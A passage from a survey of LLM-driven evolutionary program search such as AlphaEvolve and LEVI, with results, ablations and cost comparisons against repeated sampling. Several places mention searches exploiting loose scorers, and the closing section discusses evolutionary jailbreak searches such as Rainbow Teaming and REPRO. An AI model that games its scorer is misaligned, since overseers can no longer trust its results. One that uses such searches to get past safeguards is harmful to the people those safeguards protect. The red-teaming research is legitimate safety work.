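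The search worked poorly when the score didn't rise smoothly towards a solution. The team also tried it on famous conjectures that a single counterexample would refute, including Sidorenko's conjecture about networks, but found none. This is weak evidence that the conjectures are true, because the search may have missed a counterexample. Besides exploiting loose tests, AlphaEvolve sometimes settled on trivial solutions, so the scorer has to be designed to rule them out.

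### Faster software and hardware

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, where small percentages are worth a lot. Its data centres run on a scheduler called Borg, which assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are half idle. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula to reduce this waste:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

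Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take 30% of each scores −2.6, while one on which it would take 50% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory scores −5.8. The formula gives higher scores to machines where the job would take similar shares of both resources.

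AlphaEvolve evolved the formula on a simulator fed with records of past workloads, and Novikov and colleagues tested it on recent data that the search hadn't used. After Google introduced it across all its data centres, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It only ranks machines that have already passed Borg's suitability checks, so a bad formula could have wasted capacity but not crashed a job.

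A second project sped up the training of Gemini, Google's language model. Chips multiply large matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of the matrix shapes that occur in practice, and the team tested the rule on the other half. The multiplication program ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Engineers had previously spent months on this kind of tuning, and the search took days. Gemini models also generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the search sped up the training of the kind of model it uses.

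AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for a central step in language models, by 32% in one configuration. It made a more modest contribution to chip design by removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. The designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but automatic tools used later in the design process independently made the same saving.

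Systems researchers elsewhere soon adopted the method. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues used OpenEvolve on problems such as distributing jobs among cloud regions and scheduling database transactions. Some of the evolved algorithms ran up to five times as fast as the best human designs, and others cut costs by up to half. The team argues that systems research suits such searches because performance is easy to measure by running the program on a fixed workload.

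### Results of 2026

In 2026, small teams set records with very simple versions of the search. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records, found at a total cost of $28, on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. The system is a single Python script that keeps one champion program and calls a language model once per round, with no archive of varied candidates and no islands. A separate program verifies each packing.

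*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve. A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that fit in a grid of zeros and ones if no s rows and t columns have ones at all their intersections. As with cap sets, every valid grid proves a lower bound.

*ImprovEvolve* (2026) combines evolution with basin-hopping, a classical method that repeatedly jumps to a new starting point and improves the solution from there step by step. It changes the kind of program the language model has to write, on the grounds that good optimisation code is hard to write from scratch. On problems like those given to AlphaEvolve, the combination gave better solutions, some after people made small adjustments.

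TTT-Discover is a borderline case. It works on similar problems but trains the language model on each problem during the search, whereas AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve improve only the programs.

Many other mathematical results of the year came from models and agents that don't evolve a population of programs:

- Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used agents that write proofs in Lean. The best one solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. A basic agent that alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same Erdős problems, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones.
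- Station lets agents built on different language models choose their own directions, run experiments and cooperate, without a coordinator or a fixed sequence of steps. Blanco (2026), in *Station*, reports new results on five open problems.
- The computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a longstanding problem about dividing a network into round trips that each visit every node once. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes this as collaboration between a person and an AI, and lists it separately from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

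Evolutionary search is therefore only one of several ways in which AI now produces mathematics, and its published records are a small share of the total. OpenAI alone released 722 AI-generated discoveries in October, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math discoveries in major scientific milestone* (2026).

### What the successes share

*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, finds systems like AlphaEvolve particularly suitable for problems where code can build the object and a well-defined function can score it. The successes above suggest that the scoring function must also use little enough compute to run thousands of times, be exact enough to reject false solutions, and be able to rank imperfect candidates.

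Matrix multiplication meets the second condition especially well. A method with 48 multiplications is a list of coefficients, and it is correct exactly when 4,096 equations hold. Agarwal's program checked all these equations for the rational version. AlphaEvolve's scorer rounded every coefficient to an integer or half-integer before testing, so an approximately correct method could not count as a discovery.

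Exactness is harder in engineering. In the FlashAttention search, the scorer compared each new version with the original on random inputs, which can miss rare errors. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. In the scheduling and tiling projects, the team avoided this problem by letting the search change only choices that affect speed or efficiency.

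Scoring often needs careful design. The number of multiplications is a whole number that rarely improves, so most changes to a search program would not affect it. Novikov and colleagues therefore also scored each program on the share of random starts from which it reached its lowest count. A program that reached 49 more reliably could then score higher even before any program reached 48.

Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar choice with a puzzle about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches. They scored each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders, rather than counting the touching cylinders and giving every illegal arrangement a score of minus infinity. Scoring by distance rewards an arrangement for coming closer to a solution, and it made the search faster and more successful.

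Proofs lack this last property. Lean can check a finished proof exactly and with little computation, but it returns only yes or no. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about infinitely many numbers, is a problem of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that mathematicians were still verifying an AI proof of it when a human proof emerged. Evolutionary search can still contribute when part of a proof is a finite object. Georgiev and colleagues cite work in which AlphaEvolve helped to show that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

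Other problems lack a test that is easy to run. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, which rules out much of laboratory science. Some problems have a good test but need an idea that can't be reached through a series of small improvements. Georgiev and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve the wrong tool for these, and suggest that its failures could help identify them.

Finding inputs that make a chatbot misbehave only partly meets these conditions. Sending a prompt takes few resources, but the same prompt can fail one time and succeed the next, and two flat refusals look alike even if one prompt came much closer to working.

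## Which design choices shape the search?

Anyone who builds such a search has to decide which candidates to keep, which to use as parents, what to show the mutator and which model to use for it. Novikov and colleagues tested some of AlphaEvolve's choices by ablation, which means removing one component at a time and comparing the results. On matrix multiplication, they tried five changes:

- giving the language model the same starting program in every round, so that nothing evolved
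- leaving background information out of the prompt
- stopping the prompt instructions from evolving
- letting the model edit only the formula that measures error, instead of the whole file
- using a single small model instead of a mix

Each change made the results significantly worse. The results also got worse on the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, where the team removed only evolution and the background information.

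These tests did not vary the archive, so they don't show whether islands or MAP-Elites helped. The team also ran each setting only three times. Later studies, some with far more runs, compared more designs and found much less agreement between tasks.

### What to keep in the archive

The simplest archive is a single pool. The search in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses one and keeps every valid candidate, however low its score. It collects varied starting points for its first 50 rounds, then refines them.

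A pool that keeps only the highest scorers can fill up with near copies of one good program, which leaves the mutator little variety to build on. Splitting the pool into islands slows this down, because the descendants of an early leader can take over their own island but reach the others only when islands exchange candidates. In *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026), an ablation without islands gave lower scores and erratic runs, one of which found no valid program until after round 300.

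MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, protects variety more directly. The user chooses some features of a candidate and divides each into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. The algorithm then treats every new candidate the same way:

1. It scores the candidate and measures its features.
2. It finds the cell that matches those features.
3. If the cell is empty, it stores the candidate there.
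4. If the cell is occupied, it keeps whichever of the two candidates has the higher score.

Suppose a search evolves programs that pack circles into a square, and the features are the program's length and its number of loops. After a while, the archive holds seven programs with these invented scores:

| | 0–1 loops | 2–3 loops | 4 or more loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 lines | 62 | 70 | empty |
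| 20–50 lines | 66 | 80 | 74 |
| Over 50 lines | empty | 77 | 79 |

The next proposal has 35 lines and three loops, and it scores 78. That is better than five of the seven stored programs, but the algorithm discards it because its cell already holds a program that scores 80. Another proposal has 60 lines and one loop and scores only 41, less than anything in the archive, but the algorithm keeps it because its cell is empty. An archive of the seven highest scorers would have kept the first proposal and rejected the second.

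Keeping the weak program is useful if mutations can turn it into something better. For example, it might move all the circles at once while the other programs place them one by one, and score low because of a bad starting layout. If a mutation fixes the layout and the child scores 83, the search has a new best program that it would probably not have found by refining the program that scored 80.

A regular grid becomes impractical with many features. Six features with ten intervals each give a million cells, so almost every candidate would have a cell to itself and no competition. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an open system that instead places a fixed number of centre points among the possible feature values, 50 in its programming experiments. Each candidate belongs to the cell of its nearest centre, so adding features doesn't add cells. LEVI's features can describe both the code, such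 as its number of loops, and its behaviour, such as its score on each test case, while OpenEvolve's describe only the code.

Most systems begin with one program. LEVI also differs here, because it first prompts a language model for a series of programs that each take a new approach, and it keeps even the weak ones. Tanveer tested these choices on two tasks, with three runs per version. One task is to order database transactions to reduce conflicts. The other is to decide when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time.

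| Version of LEVI | Database transactions | Cheap cloud machines |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Without the varied starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |
| With simpler features | 68.0 | 45.2 |

Without the varied start, the cloud search barely improved on the earlier human-written program. The simpler features hurt results only on the cloud task. Tanveer argues that good programs for ordering transactions nearly all belong to one family, so there is little variety to protect, while several different approaches work for the cloud task.

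### Which candidates become parents

A candidate in the archive contributes only if the search picks it as a parent. Always picking the best candidate (hill climbing) exploits a good lead but can get stuck on it. Picking at random uses most proposals to modify poor programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents an open system, designed to need few proposals, that picks parents at random but gives better ones more weight. In an ablation on circle packing, this weighted choice did better than both hill climbing and unweighted random choice.

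Other searches strike the balance in several different ways. LEVI runs many workers in parallel, and some favour high scores more strongly than others do. The search for transmission programs uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each candidate that tends to be higher for better candidates, then picks the candidate with the highest number. Tree search rates a candidate by how well its descendants have done and adds a bonus if the search has rarely used it.

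A candidate's score is an imperfect predictor of its value as a parent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) examined this in searches that evolve AI agents, using four pools of four parents each and three separate mutations per parent. In all four pools, the children of a lower-scoring parent improved most on average. However, a weaker parent has more room for improvement, so its children can gain the most and still score lower than the children of a stronger parent.

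A search can also filter what the mutator produces. ShinkaEvolve turns each new program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. If the embedding is too close to that of a stored program, ShinkaEvolve rejects the new program before testing it. A language model can also judge whether the program is really new. On circle packing, the filter and judge together gave much better results than no filter.

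In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that measures of candidate novelty did not predict a search's final result. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to candidates that already scored well.

### What the mutator gets to read

FunSearch's prompts contain two earlier programs, and adding more helped little. The choice of programs may matter more than their number. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) had a language model rewrite problem descriptions so that a solver would finish faster. Showing the model a varied set of past attempts gave 1.3 times the speedup of showing it the five best, though much of that advantage came from one test problem. It made little difference whether the model saw the best attempt or the latest one.

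The mutator can also receive information beyond scores. GEPA, a system mainly for improving prompts, uses a step called reflection, in which a language model examines how a prompt performed and writes down lessons to guide the next change.

GEPA also preserves variety, by comparing prompts on each test example separately instead of only by their average. Suppose prompt A scores 90, 60 and 60 on three examples, and prompt B scores 50, 50 and 95. A has the higher average, 70 against 65, but GEPA keeps B as well because B is best on the third example. Something in B's wording works there, and a later prompt may combine it with A's strengths.

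Tanveer compared GEPA with LEVI on four standard tests of prompt optimisation, using a small open model with 8 billion parameters. GEPA raised the average score from 48.9 to 61.3, and LEVI raised it to 62.0. The experiment did not include a version of GEPA without the written lessons, so it does not show how much of GEPA's gain comes from them.

LEVI needed less than half as many test runs as GEPA, mainly because it scores prompts on a small subset of the examples. To choose the subset, it first tests five varied prompts on all the examples. It then adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

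0.5 · R + 0.5 · A − 0.15 · C

R measures how closely the subset's ranking of the five prompts matches the full set's, A measures how strongly the subset's examples separate good prompts from bad ones, and C measures how much the new example duplicates those already chosen. Selection only requires knowing which of two prompts is better, so a subset that preserves the ranking is enough. But five prompts form only ten pairs, so the subset could still misrank later prompts that are quite different.

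In a blog post on LEVI, Tanveer reports that small models do better with a skeleton of code than with a suggestion in words. A suggestion such as "Try simulated annealing" leaves too much open, while a few lines of code outlining the method give the model something concrete to complete.

### Which model writes, and how much it changes

AlphaEvolve mixes a fast model and a strong one without regard to what each proposal requires. LEVI uses the two kinds of model for different tasks. A small model makes about 90% of the proposals, each a single targeted edit to one parent. At fixed intervals, and whenever progress stalls, a stronger model receives good programs from very different parts of the archive and must write one outside all of their families. The small model tends to repeat itself, but this does little harm because a near copy usually lands in an occupied cell and is discarded unless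 it scores higher than the program already there.

This made the search much cheaper. On seven tasks from computer systems research, the published results for other frameworks came from runs that cost $15 to $30 each and used models such as GPT-5. LEVI beat the best of these results on six tasks, at $4.50 for most of them.

The systems in this comparison differed in model, budget and search design. To isolate the effect of search design, Tanveer also ran LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA with the same small model and 750 successful tests each. On the database task, LEVI finished with a score of 67.6, OpenEvolve with 59.9 and GEPA with 54.4. LEVI's score had passed 62 within its first 100 tests.

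Whether the strong model is worth its price depends on the task. Tanveer ran LEVI with and without it on a $0.50 budget. On the database task, the version without it did slightly better, scoring 67.4 against 64.7. On the cloud task, the two versions scored about the same. The third task was to spread the parts of a large AI model over many processors so that none is overloaded. The small model alone got stuck at 57.2 with programs that all had the same structure, while the full system reached 63.9. A strong model seems to help most when the search needs an approach that the small model would not come up with.

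Tanveer's blog post reports that small models also write broken code more often and are more likely to exploit weaknesses in the scorer. They make up for this by producing more candidates, which works only if tests are fast. If one test takes an hour, it makes more sense to use a larger model that produces better candidates.

ShinkaEvolve uses a bandit algorithm to choose among several models, gradually favouring those whose proposals raise the score most. On circle packing, this worked better than choosing models with equal probability. The ShinkaEvolve paper calls the advantage significant in the text and slight in a figure caption, so it was probably modest.

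The amount of code that the model rewrites also matters. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a changed line was a previously deleted line with only its numbers changed. On one programming contest problem, this was true of 20% of changed lines when a DeepSeek model wrote edits, and 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. Asking for small edits seems to push a model towards adjusting numbers, but the result comes from a single problem and doesn't show which format leads to better programs.

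All these systems normally produce each candidate with a single request to a language model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that keeps working between official tests and runs its own experiments before it submits a program. The method retains the archive and the islands, but much of the trial and error happens within the agent, which serves as the mutator.

### Systems that adjust their own search

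A search may need large changes early and small corrections near the end, so a rule that suits one stage can slow progress in another. AdaEvolve therefore adjusts how much it explores based on how much the scores have improved so far.

*EvoX* (2026) evolves the search strategy as well as the candidates. An inner loop produces candidates, while an outer loop changes the inner loop's rules. Although EvoX starts with a strategy that samples at random, it beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on most tasks, including 96% of those in mathematics and systems optimisation.

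Tanveer lists published results for both adaptive systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, on five of the systems tasks. AdaEvolve beats OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on all five, and EvoX beats them on four and ties on the fifth. EvoX adapts more than AdaEvolve but does better on only one task. LEVI, whose rules stay mostly fixed, beats both on four. These are each system's best reported runs, with different models and budgets, so small differences mean little.

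### What happens during a run

A final score doesn't show how a search reached it. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore recorded 121 complete runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, each lasting 100 rounds, on 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests. A language model sorted the edits into nine types. A person also labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed well overall.

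The best program of a run was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not produce the best program.

The most common edits adjusted numbers, such as step size, but the edits most likely to raise the score were of other types. Replacing a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of an improvement, and making the same computation more efficient had 1.61 times the odds. Adding or removing an external library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times, but there were only 104 such edits, and this was the only type on which the person and the model did not agree well.

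The searches also restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines brought back something the same line of descent had deleted, usually about five rounds before. According to an appendix, this 30% includes lines that returned with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, although the main text describes the repeated lines as exact copies. In one case, a search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. Repetition increased during 118 of the 121 runs.

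On the mathematical tasks, much of the later progress seems to have come from adjusting numbers in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which values to try next. With 24 tests per program, this matched or beat the full run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one run on a geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

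The team infers that evolution makes its structural changes early and then spends many rounds on tuning that a conventional method could do. They did not directly measure when each type of edit occurred. Even so, it seems sensible to stop a search once the structure settles and tune the numbers separately.

Breakthroughs were fairly repeatable. For each of 36 cases where a run had found a new best program, the team sent the same prompt to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from what the search had put into the prompt, and less from one lucky answer.

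### No configuration wins everywhere

Three runs per setting, the usual number in this field, are too few to tell a better design from good luck. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 configurations with more than 3.1 million proposals, across 12 combinations of four open models (3 to 120 billion parameters) and three mathematical problems.

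Their baseline was plain hill climbing. In each round, the model writes several variants of the best program so far, and the best program overall becomes the next parent. The team ran this baseline 30 or 100 times per combination to measure how much its results vary by chance. They then added the components of OpenEvolve step by step, with five runs per configuration and the same number of proposals for each.

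Keeping a larger pool of top programs gave no significant gain on any combination. Occasionally picking a parent from the whole history helped on some combinations and hurt on others. MAP-Elites, islands and extra programs in the prompt also gave no consistent gains. Simpler versions often did better than the full system.

To compare configurations overall, the team estimated how likely each one was to beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 combinations, taking the best of five runs on both sides:

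| Configuration | Chance of beating hill climbing on most combinations |
|---|---|
| Hill climbing, but with a parent from the whole history 20% of the time | 91% |
| Full OpenEvolve | 3% |

Even the 91% is not firm evidence that a little exploration helps. A configuration no better than the baseline would do this well about 2.3% of the time. But with 30 configurations, at least one is quite likely to do this well by luck, and correcting for this raises the 2.3% to 68%. No configuration was reliably better than hill climbing.

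The study covered three mathematical problems, budgets of 160 to 1,600 proposals, and models weaker than the best available. Islands and varied archives may need longer runs to help. The study also left out LEVI, so it doesn't contradict Tanveer's results. Both studies found that OpenEvolve's standard design is easy to beat.

If the best configuration can't be known in advance, a search can try several and drop the weak ones early. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with their recorded runs. The best schedule started 12 runs with different configurations and cut them to five after a quarter of the full length, two at halfway, and one at three quarters. It used as many proposals as five complete runs and reached an average score of 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five runs of hill climbing and 82.5% for five runs of one randomly chosen configuration.

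Early results are informative enough to guide which runs to cut. By the halfway point, the ranking of runs correlated strongly with the final ranking on nearly all combinations, partly because a run's best score can only rise. A tenth of the way in, the correlation was still weak to moderate, so cutting runs then would risk losing the eventual winner.

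## Does evolution do better than repeated sampling at the same cost?

Gupta and colleagues used a hill climbing baseline, and hill climbing still edits earlier programs. A more basic control is repeated sampling, also called independent sampling or best-of-N, which involves no editing. The experimenter gives a language model the same task description N times, scores every program it writes, and keeps the best one. If evolution can't beat repeated sampling at the same cost, the archive and the choice of parents add nothing, and the results come from the language model and the scorer.

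### The price of a proposal

The answer depends on how researchers measure cost. Most count proposals, so they compare a search that makes 1,000 proposals with 1,000 independent samples. *EvoX*, for example, defines its budget as a fixed number of tested programs. Counting proposals favours evolution because it ignores the length of the prompts. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description. For every evolutionary proposal, the model also has to process the parent and often other programs from the archive, and these programs tend to get longer as the search goes on.

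Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research compared evolution with repeated sampling in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. Three tasks come from computer systems research: scheduling requests to a language model service, planning data transfers between clouds, and ordering database transactions. The other two are circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Each system made 40 runs of 200 proposals on each task, 600 runs in all. As a control, the team sampled 8,000 independent programs per task.

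The logs recorded the tokens used in every call, including retries and the calls some systems make to guide their search. The last column below shows how many attempts one million tokens allows, based on the average number of tokens per attempt.

| Method | Tokens per attempt | Attempts for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 22,985 | 43 |
| EvoX | 26,992 | 37 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,907 | 29 |
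| Independent sampling | 4,064 to 6,050, depending on the task | 165 to 246 |

The usual comparison would match OpenEvolve's 43 proposals with 43 samples. Those samples cost at most 260,000 tokens, so the control would get about a quarter of the budget or less. (The prices are averages over runs of 200 proposals. A short run would get slightly more proposals for its money, because early prompts are shorter.)

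Comparisons between evolutionary systems can also give one system a larger token budget. AdaEvolve uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as OpenEvolve for the same number of proposals, so part of any lead may come from the extra tokens. Matching the number of model calls instead hardly helps, because calls get longer during a run.

### Results at equal cost

Oved and colleagues then gave both sides the same number of tokens. They excluded programs that had exploited gaps in the scorers.

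| Task | Evolution's lead over independent sampling, across the three systems |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% |
| Data transfers between clouds | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% |
| Ordering database transactions | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling a language model service | less than 1% |

Evolution's lead over repeated sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of system and task. In one of these 12, sampling was slightly ahead, which could easily be chance. The three large leads were all on the Heilbronn problem.

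In Oved and colleagues' figures, evolution's lead over repeated sampling depends only partly on how cost is counted, although they conclude that the lead is often an artefact of accounting. With the same programs excluded, the average lead was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens, and 11 of the 15 leads were 5% or less even at equal proposals. Sampling gained little from the extra attempts it got at equal tokens because it had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised its score by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on the fifth. The leads are small mainly because a freshly sampled program was already almost as good as an evolved one on most of these tasks.

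A small percentage can still matter. AlphaEvolve's circle packing beat the earlier record by only 0.07%, so a 4% lead on that task is more than fifty times that margin. Independent sampling could produce a decent packing but not a record.

The comparison also covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, because the 8,000 samples run out at 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task. At that point, evolution was still improving while sampling had levelled off, so evolution's lead would probably grow in a longer search.

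Evolution's lead also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1% to 7% on circle packing and by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks. Its lead on data transfers was 53% to 59%, compared with almost none with GPT-5 mini.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods at equal dollar cost. The budget was $20 per method for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, and all methods used Gemini 2.5 models. The first simple method was independent sampling. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, writes 20 programs, then writes 20 more while showing the model three programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless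 of score. It repeats this for ten generations before starting again from scratch.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve overall, but showing the model earlier programs closed the gap, even without selecting those programs by score. However, ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck could have changed several of these results.

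The results also varied outside mathematics. On ten programming contest problems, each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Comparing equal numbers of programs normally favours evolution, so this is a strong result for sampling. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised search system, in only two, while sequential conditioned sampling did so in six.

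Gideoni and colleagues found that the set-up around a search could matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. Another problem was to improve the bound in an inequality from analysis, where lower is better. Every method improved the old bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large.

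### Editing without an archive

A full evolutionary system differs from independent sampling in two ways. The model revises programs, and it draws on an archive of many programs. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two differences in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*. They used 40 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and gave each search 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every call counted towards the budget, and the team recorded its predictions before running the experiments.

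One method, independent refinement, revises programs but has no archive. The model writes a program and revises it using its results on the public test cases, for six turns in total. Then it starts again from the problem statement. The team's own system, FlashEvolve, usually starts each new attempt from the best program so far. The scores below are on AtCoder's scale and come from hidden test cases.

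| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

ShinkaEvolve did no better than independent sampling, and both refinement methods did clearly better than either. Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which helps explain why it tested so few new ones. The small number of programs only partly explains its score, because with twice the tokens it tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored 108 points lower. In a separate batch, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both refinement methods.

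Starting from the best program instead of the problem statement made no clear difference. The benefit seems to come from letting the model correct a program after seeing how it performed, and this doesn't require an archive.

Xu and colleagues adapted ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve themselves, so their versions may not perform as well as the originals. The advantage of refinement over sampling is also less general than it appears in the table. FlashEvolve led sampling by 260 points on the ten problems the team had used during development and by 67 on the other 30, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. Its leads on another benchmark and on ten newer contests were small and could also be due to chance. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five methods tested scored within 42 points of each other.

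In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) also found that the result depended on the task. Their method is hill climbing, with up to 512 edits of the best program so far in each round. In their control, the model keeps editing the original program. Both prompts contain a program, so equal numbers of attempts are closer to equal costs than in most studies. Editing the best program did clearly better on circle packing but made no significant difference on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

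A search can also combine editing with fresh starts by dividing its budget among several independent runs. The IBM team's companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that the best division varied with the system, task and budget, and that the choice of division could change which system won. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led when each system had one run, but EvoX led when each kept the best result from forty runs.

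The builders of AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve do not appear to have replied directly to these comparisons in print. ShinkaEvolve's builders took part in one of them. Risi works at Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, and the system's lead author helped Gideoni and colleagues run ShinkaEvolve, which makes it less likely that they set it up badly.

The closest thing to a response from Google DeepMind, by Chaudhuri and colleagues, suggests the same conclusion. On nine Erdős problems, their basic agent matched their best system, which uses evolution. The basic agent only makes independent attempts and revises the proof within each one. The team, which includes several of AlphaEvolve's builders, sees a shift "toward simple agentic loops as LLMs become more capable". But they tested the basic agent only on those nine problems, and the best system was still cheaper on the harder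 ones.

### When editing beats starting afresh

A simple calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a good program needs several separate ideas, and a fresh program has a one in ten chance of containing each. With three ideas, one fresh program in a thousand has them all. Now suppose an edit has a one in ten chance of adding the next missing idea and keeps those already there. Starting from a program with none of the ideas, the search needs about ten edits for each. If an edit costs six times as much as a fresh sample, the average costs are:

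| Ideas needed | Sampling, number of samples | Editing, cost in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 300 |

Sampling does better when a task needs only one idea, the two methods are about equal when it needs two, and editing does better by a widening margin as the number increases further. This fits Oved and colleagues' explanation for the Heilbronn problem, where a good program can keep improving through many successive edits. It also suggests that a stronger language model makes sampling more competitive on a given task, because the programs it writes from scratch already contain more of what the task needs.

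The calculation assumes that the score rises with each idea. If the score is only pass or fail, editing loses its advantage. Test results and error messages can help the model identify what is missing. When Xu and colleagues limited the feedback in independent refinement to the total score and the number of valid test cases, the share of partly failing programs that the next revision fully repaired fell from 52% to 36%, but the final scores did not clearly fall.

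Editing can also keep a search stuck on a bad program. On one AtCoder problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine, the first program it stored passed no test cases, and neither did any later one. Since programs that pass nothing count as equal, the search kept returning to the first. Starting from scratch would have given it a chance to escape. Xu and colleagues found that when FlashEvolve built only on programs that passed at least one case, it found a valid program in two of three runs.

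### Has anyone run this control on adversarial prompts?

No published study appears to have compared evolution with independent sampling on adversarial prompts using equal tokens or computing power. The closest comparison is in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which tests *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a method that uses MAP-Elites to collect varied adversarial prompts, against a control that writes every prompt from scratch instead of mutating a parent. The evolutionary version had a higher attack success rate against a Llama 2 chat model, but *Robust Agents* does not mention matching tokens or computing power.

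That omission may matter less for prompts than for programs. Evolution and sampling both have to run the target model, and often a judge model, to test each adversarial prompt. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) estimates an attack's total computation by multiplying each model's size by twice the number of tokens it processes and adding up the results.

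Suppose a mutator with 7 billion parameters processes 500 tokens to write a fresh prompt and 2,000 to edit an old one. The target and the judge have 70 billion parameters each and process 1,000 tokens each. By this formula, an edited prompt takes only about 7% more compute than a fresh one, because the target and the judge use most of the compute in both cases. With a large mutator and a small target, the difference would be much larger.

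Other studies of attacks leave the question open in different ways:

- *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a genetic search with a language model that rewrites its own prompts. The genetic search tested a median of 720 candidates per case and the language model 24, a mismatch that the paper states openly.
- Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report that their evolutionary search succeeded against all 36 target models. They took the figures for rival methods from earlier papers with different judges and budgets, and say that the results are therefore not a ranking.
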